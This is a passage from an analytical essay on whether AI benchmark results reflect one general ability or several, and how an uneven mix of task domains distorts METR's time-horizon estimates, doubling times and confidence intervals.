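The order of the two models reverses between subjects, which a single ability cannot produce. The software lead is small, however. Three points on the index correspond to a factor of only about 1.5 in the time horizon by Ho and colleagues' conversion, and 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. Such a lead could be an estimation error on its own, but it is more convincing because the first two analyses also found Claude models relatively strong at agentic or software work, and Epoch AI found them relatively weak at advanced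 mathematics.

Zhu's data offer weak evidence of the same division. Four of the 12 benchmarks represent professional or agentic work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench and two tests of customer service with tools. After removing the trend in scores by release date, Zhu extracted three factors. All four benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor, with an average loading of 0.72, compared with 0.32 for the other eight. But none of the usual rules for choosing the number of factors supports keeping three, and Zhu treats the grouping as exploratory.

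### Whether more factors improve predictions

Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. For the four professional and agentic benchmarks, the plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, while three factors explained 81%. Using three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Three factors also improved predictions for seven of the other eight benchmarks.

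That gain could arise even if there were only one ability, because the factor-based prediction can give less weight to noisy benchmarks, whereas the plain average weights them all equally. Curved relationships between benchmarks could also produce it. When an easy benchmark approaches 100%, its scores stop rising while those on a hard one continue to climb, and a linear method may need a second factor to fit that curve. Prediction methods based on decision trees can fit it with a single index, and with those methods the single index did better than three factors. However, they were less accurate overall, so this result is not conclusive.

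Answers to individual questions allow a stricter comparison. Hardy and colleagues studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard using confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst specifies possible structures in advance and checks how well each reproduces the correlations between questions. They repeated the analysis on many random selections of questions from six benchmarks. The table shows four of the six structures they compared. RMSEA measures how far a structure departs from the observed correlations, so lower is better. For AUC, higher is better.

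| Structure | RMSEA | AUC on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| One ability for all benchmarks | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One ability per benchmark, with correlations | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A model with a single ability reproduces the correlations between benchmarks quite well but is less accurate at predicting individual answers, whereas one with unrelated abilities predicts answers better but doesn't reproduce the correlations as well. Only the last structure, the bifactor model, does well on both. The model with correlated abilities fits the observed correlations equally well but predicts poorly, which suggests that it is too flexible and partly fits noise.

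Hardy and colleagues conclude that a single ability cannot adequately explain these data, although there is a strong general factor. They are less sure that the additional abilities correspond to the benchmarks, because the more flexible structures still fitted well when they assigned questions to benchmarks at random. Some of the remaining correlation therefore spans different benchmarks, and may come from shared question formats or answering habits.

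### A fit with four abilities

In September 2026, researchers extended Epoch AI's index from one ability to four. In their compensatory model, each benchmark has its own positive weight for each ability. They also included groups of people, from average individuals to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models. The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

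| Ability | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Questions in chemistry and biology, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | The Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro and other long tasks |
| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ |

A statistical model with four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than a model with one, by about 1,000 nats (standard error 33). It also predicted them better than a model with three abilities, by about 190 nats.

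The identity of the four abilities is much less certain. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and a typical test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, repeated runs of the fit produced two different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore added two assumptions. Experts had to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and each new release in a line of models was expected to improve on the previous one, though the data could override this second assumption. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four abilities, but four of the runs still placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic ability.

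Removing the two assumptions worsened the four-ability fit's predictions by only about 107 nats, a small part of its advantage over the one-ability fit. So the assumptions mainly determine which abilities the fit produces, and the evidence for more than one ability barely depends on them.

Other features of the data make that case look stronger than it is for AI models alone. People find ARC-AGI easy and graduate science questions hard, while the reverse is true of many models, so the human groups are part of the reason a single ability fits poorly. The fit also treats each reasoning setting of a model as a separate test-taker. When the researchers left out one score, the same model's score on that benchmark at another setting often remained in the data. A fit with four abilities can capture the model's peculiarities from this near-duplicate, just as it could from repeated runs of an agent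 on one task. A better test would include only AI models and leave out the scores from all of a model's settings together.

The legacy ability may separate old tests from new ones as much as it separates one skill from another, because its eight purest benchmarks have no results for models released after mid-2024. The evidence for the agentic ability is stronger, because Epoch AI's second component and Zhu's three-factor solution also group agentic benchmarks together. However, the three analyses share some models and benchmarks, and a developer with better scaffolds would score high on this ability in all of them.

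### Whether the general factor is weakening

If developers have begun to specialise, the first component should account for less variance among recent models than among older ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports such a decline on four benchmarks: MMLU, two sets of mathematics problems and a programming test.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
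|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer links the last drop to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved most on hard mathematics, where long chains of reasoning help, and less on tests of broad recall.

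Four models are far too few to establish this. Four unrelated benchmarks, scored on four models, would produce a first component explaining about 60% of the variance on average, so 64% is hardly above chance. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample cannot confirm a second factor. The best models were also close to the maximum score on some of these tests by late 2024. When models differ by only a point or two, more of the variation is noise, and correlations fall even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before.

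The first component is still large in newer data, accounting for 79% of the variance across 12 benchmarks in Zhu's collection, captured in July 2026. Pooling models with different release dates probably raises that figure. After Zhu adjusted for release date, the leading factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the effect of the adjustment is poorly known.

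### Two readings of a strong general factor

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only improve models by raising it. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take their own work to improve, and developers improve all these abilities at once because customers want models that can do everything.

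AI systems have shown both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict text and turned out to be good at many language tasks that had required specialised systems.

Psychologists have long had a similar dispute about people, as Krakauer recounts. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general intelligence underlies performance on all of them. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations arise if each test draws on many small abilities and different tests happen to share some of them. A general factor describes the correlations under either account, but it causes them only under Spearman's.

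Size is an obvious common cause of language models' scores on different tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in ordinary factor analyses is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. In Kearns's data, removing the part of each score that size predicts lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which determine the scores. This model predicted results on held-out tests better than a method that extracts capabilities from the scores without separating out size. The role of size is compatible with either a single ability or many separate ones, because a larger model could have more of that one ability or more of each.

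Hardy and colleagues estimated how model size and instruction tuning relate to general ability and to benchmark-specific abilities. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 1.05-unit rise in general ability and almost no change (−0.08) in the ability specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions exactly. Instruction tuning was associated with a 1.82-unit rise in the IFEval ability and a small fall (−0.22) in general ability. Developers can therefore improve at least one skill without making the model better at everything, which contradicts the pure form of the deep reading. Following instructions exactly may be unusually easy to train separately, so the same may not be true of cybersecurity or research.

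Epoch AI regards its second component as a little evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data and practice environments for particular industries. If skill transferred freely between domains, much of this spending would be unnecessary. But developers might buy such data because varied practice improves the general ability.

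### Predictions for an unfamiliar domain

The two readings differ most clearly about work for which no developer has trained its models:

| | One underlying ability | Many abilities improved together |
|---|---|---|
| Which models do best at first | Those that lead in other domains | Those whose training happened to include similar work |
| Progress before developers train for the domain | Continues as general ability rises | Slow, except where skills transfer |
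| Effect of training for the domain | Models improve elsewhere too | Models improve mainly in that domain |

Under the first reading, all models may still do badly in a new domain, but their ranking should stay the same. METR's finding that computer use was about two years behind other domains therefore fits both readings. Computer use may be hard for every agent, or developers may have started training for it later.

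A good test needs tasks unlike anything in the training data, but Epoch AI points out that outsiders do not know what the training data contain. It also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make unfamiliar domains look more separate than they are.

Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for language models and gave them to ten models. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as expected if one ability underlies both. But one component, a set of visual puzzles that require completing a pattern of shapes, correlated at only 0.09 with that average. With ten models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The researchers also turned off reasoning for two models on the puzzles because long reasoning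 exhausted the output limit, and doing so could have changed the ranking.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a more practical test, made up of tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, and Epoch AI grades the results by the standards it applies to its employees. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They were also within two points of each other on the index.

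The next versions of these models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level at the top of the index but scored differently on Epoch AI's tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch AI's tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. If these averages were success rates, the gap would be 0.9 logits, or a factor of 2.8 in the time horizon at a slope of 0.6.

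If one ability explained all the results, two models with the same index score should also score about the same on these tasks. A 17-point gap would be expected if Fable 5.2 were particularly strong at this kind of work, which resembles the agentic benchmarks on which earlier Claude models did well. But the tasks come from a single organisation, and partial credit on a few long assignments is a noisy measure. A strength shared by Claude models in general should also have appeared in October, when the leading Claude and GPT models were level. The strength may instead be new to Fable 5.2, in which case someone choosing between the two models in November could not have learned of it from the index or their predecessors' results.

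## What several abilities do to a single horizon number

METR's fit gives each agent one horizon, even if the agent's results depend on several abilities. If agents have different strengths, that horizon is an average over the kinds of work in the suite. Its value then depends on how many tasks of each kind METR included at each length.

### The pooled curve

Let w_d(t) be domain d's share of the tasks that take humans a time t, and let h_ad be agent a's horizon in that domain. The agent's average chance of success on tasks of that length is

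P_a(t) = Σ_d w_d(t) σ(β (log₂ h_ad − log₂ t))

The pooled horizon is the t at which P_a(t) equals 50%. METR's regression fits the logistic curve closest to P_a(t), so its horizon should be near this value but may not match it exactly.

Agent A from case 2 has horizons of 240 minutes in software and 15 minutes in cybersecurity, agent B has a horizon of 60 minutes in both, and the slope is 0.6. If half the tasks at every length come from each domain, both agents have a pooled horizon of 60 minutes, because A succeeds on 77% of one-hour software tasks and 23% of one-hour cybersecurity tasks, which averages to 50%, the same as B's rate.

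The two agents differ on shorter tasks. A task of 7.5 minutes is five doublings below A's software horizon and one below its cybersecurity horizon, so A's logits are 3.0 and 0.6. It succeeds on 95% of software tasks and 65% of cybersecurity tasks of that length, for an average of just under 80%. B is three doublings below its horizon in both domains, so its logit is 1.8 and it succeeds 86% of the time. A's 80% horizon is about 7 minutes and B's is 12.

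A's pooled curve is flatter because the formula averages success rates rather than logits. At one hour, A's success rate in each domain falls by 0.6 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.107, per doubling of task length. B's falls by 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.15. Dividing by 0.25 converts these to logit slopes at a success rate of 50%, 0.43 for A and 0.6 for B.

An agent whose horizon differs between domains has a flatter pooled curve, but the effect is too small to be a useful test for such differences. If the agent's horizons in two equally common domains differ by a factor of four, the pooled slope drops only from 0.6 to 0.55. Barry could not usefully estimate differences in slope between agents from METR's runs, and an agent's curve can also be flat for other reasons.

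A's horizon also depends on the share of software tasks. If that share is w, setting P_A(t) to 50% and simplifying gives

sinh(0.6 log₂(t/60)) = (2w − 1) sinh(1.2)

where sinh x is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2 and t is in minutes. With three quarters software, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 1.509, or 0.755. The number whose sinh is 0.755 is 0.697, and dividing by 0.6 gives 1.16 doublings. A's horizon is therefore 60 × 2^1.16, or about 134 minutes. As a check, A succeeds on 62% of software tasks and 13% of cybersecurity tasks of that length, and three quarters of 62% plus one quarter of 13% is 50%.

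| Share of software tasks | A's 50% horizon | A's 80% horizon | B's 50% horizon | B's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 27 minutes | 4 minutes | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 7 minutes | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 75% | 134 minutes | 17 minutes | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 100% | 240 minutes | 48 minutes | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |

B's horizon is the same for any mix of tasks, because B is equally good at both kinds of work. A's grows fivefold as the share of software tasks rises from one quarter to three quarters. A has the longer 50% horizon when software makes up more than half the tasks, but it has the longer 80% horizon only when software makes up more than about two thirds. Between those two shares, A has the longer 50% horizon and B has the longer 80% horizon.

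### When the mix changes with task length

In METR's suite, unlike in the discussion so far, the mix changes with task length. The shortest tasks are single steps of software work, and the five RE-Bench tasks are long research problems. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a LessWrong essay, objects to putting such different work on one scale. It argues that tasks can be computationally, interpersonally or scientifically hard, and doubts that human time is a common unit for all three.

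A task mix that changes with task length can distort the measured rate of progress even when agents have only one ability. Suppose every agent's cybersecurity horizon is a quarter of its software horizon, and both double every four months. In one suite, all 15-minute tasks are software, all four-hour tasks are cybersecurity, and the software share falls by 25 percentage points with each doubling of length. An agent's pooled horizon is 15 minutes when its software horizon is 15 minutes. Its pooled horizon reaches four hours when its cybersecurity horizon does, and by then its software horizon is 16 hours. The software horizon has doubled six times, which takes 24 months, while the pooled horizon has doubled only four times. The suite therefore shows a doubling time of six months instead of four.

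If the suite is reversed, so that the short tasks are cybersecurity and the long ones software, an agent with a pooled horizon of 15 minutes has a software horizon of one hour, which needs only two doublings to reach four hours. Those two doublings take eight months. The pooled horizon doubles four times in the same period, so its doubling time appears to be two months. The agents and their progress are the same in both suites. A single logistic curve would blur the effect, because it is also fitted to results far from the horizon, but would not remove it.

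The reversed suite also has a range where tasks take humans much longer but aren't much harder for agents, like the flat part of the curve that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's data.

When tasks draw on several abilities, changing the mix of tasks affects agents differently. In the suite that moves from software to cybersecurity as tasks get longer, A and B both still have a 50% horizon of one hour. But the short tasks now suit A and the long ones don't, so A's success curve becomes steeper than B's. A's 80% horizon rises from 7 minutes to 24, twice B's, although A itself has not changed.

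Suppose A's developer then works only on software and leaves the cybersecurity horizon at 15 minutes. In this suite, A's pooled horizon could never exceed about 82 minutes, even if A solved every software task. The longer tasks measure an ability the developer had not tried to improve, so a reader of the chart might wrongly conclude that progress had stopped.

The newest suite, the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, may raise this problem again because it includes work that depends on judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If such work becomes more common among longer tasks, further growth in the horizon will depend more on judgement and less on the coding skill that produced the earlier growth.

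### Doubling times and extrapolation

When domains improve at different speeds, the pooled doubling time also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose agents' horizons in software and cybersecurity both start at one hour, then double every four months in software and every eight in cybersecurity. If the two domains have equal shares of the tasks and equal slopes, the pooled horizon is the geometric mean of the two horizons, so it doubles every 5.3 months.

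If three quarters of a suite's tasks are software and the rest are cybersecurity, the pooled doubling time starts at about 4.6 months and gradually falls toward four. Once cybersecurity lags far behind, an agent must solve two thirds of the software tasks to reach 50% overall, and the pooled horizon stays at a little under half the software horizon. The pooled trend seems to accelerate even though progress is steady in both domains.

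These differences grow when someone extends the trend. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original study's main authors calls the predicted date of a one-month horizon, meaning 167 working hours, one of the most important results. In the example with equal shares, the dates are far apart:

| Horizon | Months until it reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|
| Software | 30 |
| Pooled, equal shares | 39 |
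| Cybersecurity | 59 |

When the pooled horizon reaches one month of work, the software horizon is over five months and the cybersecurity horizon is about 30 hours. Someone who used the pooled date to prepare for month-long cyberattacks would expect them 20 months too early.

All of METR's tasks in the suite the note discusses are self-contained, whereas most tasks that take people months require collaboration. If collaboration draws on an ability that short coding tasks don't measure, extending the trend to month-long tasks assumes that this ability will improve as fast as the abilities they do measure.

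*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the horizons implied by METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. At a slope of 0.6, both gaps correspond to a shift of about three logits. The similar ratios at the two companies are consistent with a shift that applies to all agents alike. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation predicts, which a constant shift cannot explain. However, the extrapolated horizons are estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, so part of the growing gap may come from that conversion.

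### The 14 tasks between one and four hours

In 2025, the best agents' horizons lay in a range where the original suite had just 14 tasks. These were mostly machine learning engineering tasks and "capture the flag" cybersecurity contests, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. *How to game the METR plot* could not identify the exact 14 tasks, so it inferred these categories from HCAST's descriptions of tasks lasting 1.5 to 3.5 hours.

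The post's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes. It succeeded on almost 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, but on none between two and four hours. Only six tasks were in the longer range, and most were cybersecurity contests. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training on cybersecurity because it could be misused. If so, the 59 minutes combines a longer horizon in some kinds of work with a shorter one in cybersecurity. A suite with different two-to-four-hour tasks would then have given a different number.

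Six failures are weak evidence for this explanation. An agent with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should succeed on about 28% of three-hour tasks. If the tasks were otherwise independent, it would fail all six about 14% of the time, even if it had no special weakness in cybersecurity.

The horizon cannot show whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet was weak at cybersecurity or at long tasks in general, because it barely depends on which tasks an agent solves. The post recovered METR's exponential trend using only each model's overall accuracy and the distribution of task lengths, with the slope fixed at 0.7. A METR employee replied that many other curves also produce the trend, since task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and scores rise at a steady rate. That reply defends the trend against the charge that the logistic curve created it, but it does not help explain Claude's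 weakness.

### Opus 4.6 without the public tasks

About 15% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are public, including all five from RE-Bench. In his March 2026 note for METR, Barry re-estimated the horizons without the public tasks, mainly to check whether models had benefited from seeing them before. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

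Barry traced almost all of this to RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 already solved one of the five tasks every time, and Opus 4.6 did far better on the other four:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 as a chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Getting a language model to solve programming contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predicting the best settings for a large training run from small ones | 25% | 86% |
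| Repairing a model with scrambled embeddings | 50% | 100% |

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. These tasks reward steady optimisation of a score, and Opus 4.6 also did well on similar tasks in Anthropic's own tests. Barry suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon. Each RE-Bench task appears from its name to be its own family. If so, each has full weight in the fit, twice that of a task from a family of four.

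Removing the tasks also changes comparisons with other agents. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later, and its horizon on the full suite is 2.4 times as long, for a doubling time of two months. If Opus 4.5's horizon is still about five hours on the private tasks, the ratio is only 1.4 and the doubling time is almost five months. Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.3 Codex would similarly shrink from 1.8 times to about 1.1.

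Which horizon is more useful depends on the work, because the RE-Bench results matter more to someone planning to use Opus 4.6 for machine learning optimisation than to someone with other work. Even so, 7 hours 11 minutes is within the 95% confidence interval for the full suite, which Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours.

### A new suite and a faster trend

METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1 changed more than a few tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, as METR reported in January. The estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up:

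| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the later version of GPT-4 on the old suite and 59 times on the new one. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* presented the faster estimates as the most relevant news in the release. METR was more cautious, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and therefore show a slightly different trend. The two doubling times also come from somewhat different sets of models, and their confidence intervals overlap widely.

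Some horizons rose and others fell, so the new tasks can't be uniformly harder or easier for their length. One explanation is that the new suite draws more on abilities that recent models have and GPT-4 lacks. But a single ability would also explain the result if the changes made tasks of a few minutes harder for their length and tasks of a few hours easier. Comparing agents of similar overall ability on the old and new tasks could help distinguish between these explanations.

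### What METR's confidence intervals cover

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. For each agent, it draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks. It recalculates the weights, fits the curve and repeats this many times. The confidence interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

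This captures some of the uncertainty about the mix, because a random draw of families may contain more software or more cybersecurity than the full suite. Suppose an agent's horizon depended on 20 equally weighted families, half from each domain. The software share would vary between draws with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. A shift of that size would change A's horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and leave B's unchanged.

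However, the bootstrap draws vary around METR's mix of task families. If three quarters of the families are software, A's interval will centre on about 134 minutes. A company whose work is one quarter software needs the 27-minute figure, and enlarging the suite without changing its mix would not bring the estimate closer to that figure. The bootstrap also can't represent a domain that the suite leaves out.

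The bootstrap also treats the suite's domains as fixed. If METR had sampled its handful of domains from a much wider range of work, an analyst would need to resample whole domains, and the intervals would be far wider. Resampling families also preserves any change in the mix of domains with task length. Each family keeps its own task lengths, so if most long families are cybersecurity, the same will be true in most draws.

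METR's intervals account for the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks. Its two suites overlap heavily, so the new estimates should usually fall well inside the old intervals. But the new horizon for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 is 3.6 minutes, below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

Bootstrapping each agent separately discards information that is useful for comparing them. An analyst could instead fit both agents to the same set of task families in each resample and record the ratio of their horizons. Difficulty that both agents share would largely cancel out. The ratio would still vary if the agents have different strengths, and if it often crossed 1, the ranking would depend on which families METR included.

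The intervals also leave out uncertainty in the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including it widens the horizons' intervals by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

### Ways to report more than one ability

The most direct remedy is to publish a horizon for each domain. For A, readers would then see 240 and 15 minutes instead of 60. But each estimate would be noisier. If METR split its suite into four equally informative domains, each domain's standard error would be twice as large on the logarithmic scale, so an interval of a factor of two in each direction would widen to a factor of four. METR acknowledged in a January 2026 note that the original data were insufficient for some analyses of subsets.

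Shelby Haberman, a statistician at Educational Testing Service, proposed a test in 2008 for deciding whether an exam should report separate subscores. The test compares two estimates of a person's true ability in one part of the exam, one based on the score for that part and the other on the total score. The subscore is worth reporting if its estimate has the smaller error on average. When abilities are closely correlated, the total score can give the better estimate because it depends on more questions, which makes it less noisy.

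The analyst calculates what share of the variance in true domain ability each estimate explains. For the domain score, this share equals the score's reliability. For the total score, it equals the total's reliability multiplied by the squared correlation between true domain ability and true overall ability.

Suppose there are four domains with 25 tasks each, and each agent has an even chance on every task. The standard error of a domain ability is then 0.4 logits. If horizons within a domain typically vary by a factor of two among agents of similar date, the standard deviation of true ability is 0.6 logits. The domain score's reliability is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. The result of the test depends on how closely the domains correlate:

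| Correlation between domain abilities | Variance explained by the domain score | Variance explained by the total score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 53% |
| 0.7 | 69% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 83% |

At a correlation of 0.9, an agent's total score is a better guide to its cybersecurity ability than its cybersecurity score. The two become equally good when each domain has about 100 tasks. At a correlation of 0.5, the cybersecurity score is clearly better with just 25 tasks per domain. The test averages over agents, so a total score that passes it can still be far off for an agent as uneven as A.

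Combining both scores usually works better than choosing one. In the extended horizon equation, the analyst can estimate a general ability for each agent and pull its domain deviations, γ, towards zero, with noisier deviations pulled further. Suppose an agent does 0.6 logits better in cybersecurity than its overall ability predicts, which would double its horizon there. If the standard error is 0.4 and true deviations are typically about 0.3, the best estimate keeps 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.16), or 36%, of the difference. The agent's cybersecurity horizon would then be about 1.3 times what its overall ability predicts. If the agent really is that much better at cybersecurity, more tasks would move the estimate closer to a factor of two.

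This approach uses all the data, but it makes unusual agents look more ordinary than they are, and its results depend on an estimate of how much agents typically vary. METR would also have to fit all agents together, so adding a new agent could slightly change earlier agents' horizons, which cannot happen now.

Fixed domain weights would instead keep a domain from gaining influence on the overall horizon when more of its tasks are added. METR could choose a standard mix, such as a quarter of the weight for each of four domains, and apply it at every task length and in every version of the suite. A new batch of cybersecurity tasks would then make the cybersecurity estimate more precise without changing its weight. Demographers similarly apply a standard age mix when they compare death rates between countries with different age structures.

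Fixed weights need tasks from every domain at every length, which METR doesn't have. If some range of task lengths had ten cybersecurity tasks, two machine learning tasks, one software task and one reasoning task, equal domain weights would make the software task and the reasoning task each count for a quarter of the result. The 14 tasks would then be about as informative as six equally weighted ones. Choosing weights is also partly a judgement about which work matters, and no weights can rank A and B in a way that holds for every user.

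METR could publish each agent's horizon under several task mixes, so that readers could see which agents' horizons depend on the mix and use the figure for the mix closest to their own work. As the share of software tasks rose from one quarter to three quarters, A's horizon would rise from 27 to 134 minutes, while B's would stay at 60.

### The case for one number

A single horizon is most useful for measuring progress over many years. Suppose horizons double every seven months for six years, or about 10.3 times. Suppose also that the task mix makes the last agent's horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.2, like A's. A doubling time calculated from the first and last agents would be 6.3 or 7.9 months instead of seven. That error matters little to someone who wants to know whether progress takes months or decades.

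METR's two suites give the same long-run doubling time, 196 days since 2019, when the old suite's estimates for the three earliest models are added to both. Sharing those estimates makes agreement more likely, but the doubling times matched even though later models' horizons changed by as much as 57% between suites. ErnestScribbler's doubling times also moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Those versions changed how the analysis treats human times rather than the mix of domains, so they provide little evidence about the effect of several abilities.

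A single horizon number also has practical advantages. It uses data from all the tasks, so it is less noisy than a horizon for one domain, and it gives analysts fewer chances to pick the domain that supports the conclusion they favour. A reply to *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that a trend can be useful without a theory of what it measures, as with the scaling laws that predict a language model's error from its size and training data. The essay's author agrees that a crude measure may help with prediction, but doubts that progress on simple software tasks is much help in predicting when AI will acquire very different abilities.

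The advantage disappears over short periods. If horizons double every four months, the same 2.2-fold error at the end of one year would put the estimated doubling time anywhere from 2.9 to 6.5 months. An error of that size is also far larger than many of the gaps between leading agents. In a January 2026 note, METR advises against caring whether a new model is just below the previous best, 10% above it or 20% above it.
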